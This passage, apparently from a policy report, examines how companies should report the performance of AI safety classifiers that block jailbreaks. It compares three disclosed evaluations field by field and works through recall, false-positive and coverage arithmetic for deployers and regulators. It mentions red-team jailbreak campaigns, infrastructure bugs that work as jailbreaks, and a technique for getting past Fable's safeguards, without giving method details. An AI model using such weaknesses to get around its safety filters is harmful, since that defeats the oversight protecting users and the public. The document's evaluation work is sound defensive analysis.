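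Coverage should also account for software faults. While developing their system, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Testing the classifier separately from the rest of the product would miss such bugs, so a company should say whether its figure comes from a test of the whole system.

### Three claims compared with the list

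The table applies the list to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 blocks a reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and the model card for OpenAI's image classifier. The last column is based on accounts of the card by ROOST, Rodriguez and colleagues, and Newsroom America, so the card itself may include details marked "not in the accounts".

| Field | Fable 5's 99 percent | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | OpenAI's image-classifier card |
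|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | "Cases" of one technique, undefined | Testers' queries; live queries | Images |
| Source and size of test set | Blank | About 198,000 attempts on eight target questions | Past NCMEC cases and users' uploads; size not in the accounts |
| Labelling rule and grader | Blank | Models apply a rubric; agreement with people blank | Categories defined; grader not in the accounts |
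| Threshold | Blank | Given for earlier designs, blank for the final system | Trade-offs described; launch setting not in the accounts |
| Recall, interval, subgroups | Over 99%; the rest blank | One serious failure in place of recall; the rest blank | Results by age, race and sex; intervals not in the accounts |
| False-positive rate on live traffic | Blank | 0.05% of queries refused, a close substitute if harm is rare | Only a relative fall in flags in the accounts |
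| Precision over a range of base rates | Blank | Blank | Says why precision changes; range not in the accounts |
| Coverage | Blank | Blank | Varies by customer; video untested |
| Attempts allowed | Blank | Total attempts and hours; limit per tester blank | Not in the accounts |
| Version and date | Classifier released July 1, 2026 | Final system, December 2025 | Launch version, November 2026 |
| Who measured | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside testers | OpenAI, with help from NCMEC, and three customers |

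The Fable 5 claim omits most of the eleven fields on this list. It was one sentence in an announcement, with no room for them all, but Anthropic could have linked to a longer report. The company accepts the principle behind the list, since its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives much more detail, but it doesn't give an interval for its final system's vulnerability rate. That system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 5 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the first-generation design. The 95 percent interval for a single vulnerability in that many attempts runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the older design's rate. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older one, a test of this size would still find at most one vulnerability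 about one time in nine. The final system is probably stronger, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

The paper also gives details that a reader couldn't learn from the two rates alone. The two tests differed. Before testing its later designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers the old questions with their grading rubrics. These changes could have made the attacks more or less successful. The paper counts only queries from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people who were using the program for something else.

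Only OpenAI's card breaks recall down by group, which is how outsiders learned of the classifier's weakness on images tagged as Black.

### What deployers and regulators need

A company that deploys a filter in its own product needs to know how many false alarms to expect, how long they will take to review and whether the filter will change. The company can measure the number of false alarms better than the vendor can. Suppose it runs the filter on 50,000 of its own conversations without acting on the results, and the filter flags 250. If harm is very rare, nearly all of these are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is about 0.5 percent, give or take 0.06 percentage points. With 200,000 conversations a month, the company should expect about 1,000 false alarms, which would take a reviewer about 33 hours at two minutes each.

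The company can check the filter's stability by rerunning it on the same 10,000 harmless conversations after each update. A rise from 50 flags to 100 would be far too large to be due to chance. Deployers therefore need vendors to offer a trial, disclose the threshold and announce changes. They have to rely on published figures mainly for recall, because few have enough labelled harmful cases to measure it themselves.

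Regulators are more concerned with the harm that gets through, and they need figures they can compare across companies. Suppose one company examines 99 percent of its traffic with a recall of 95 percent, while another examines 80 percent with a recall of 98 percent. If harm is spread evenly across traffic, the first catches about 94 percent of all harm and the second about 78 percent, even though the second can advertise a higher detection rate. Regulators can't calculate these totals without knowing each company's coverage, the share of traffic it examines, and they can't trust the comparison unless both companies measured recall on the same cases.

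False alarms that block useful research matter to regulators too, as GovAI acknowledges in its fourth principle. But a regulator rarely needs to know how many minutes a company's reviewers spend on each flag, and a deployer rarely needs the industry-wide number of misses. A standard could give each a short version of the same report.

Regulators also need the figures before a crisis. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, when people began to fear that someone could get around Fable's safeguards, officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. With a completed report on the launch version, officials could have rerun its tests using the technique from Amazon's researchers and measured how far recall fell.
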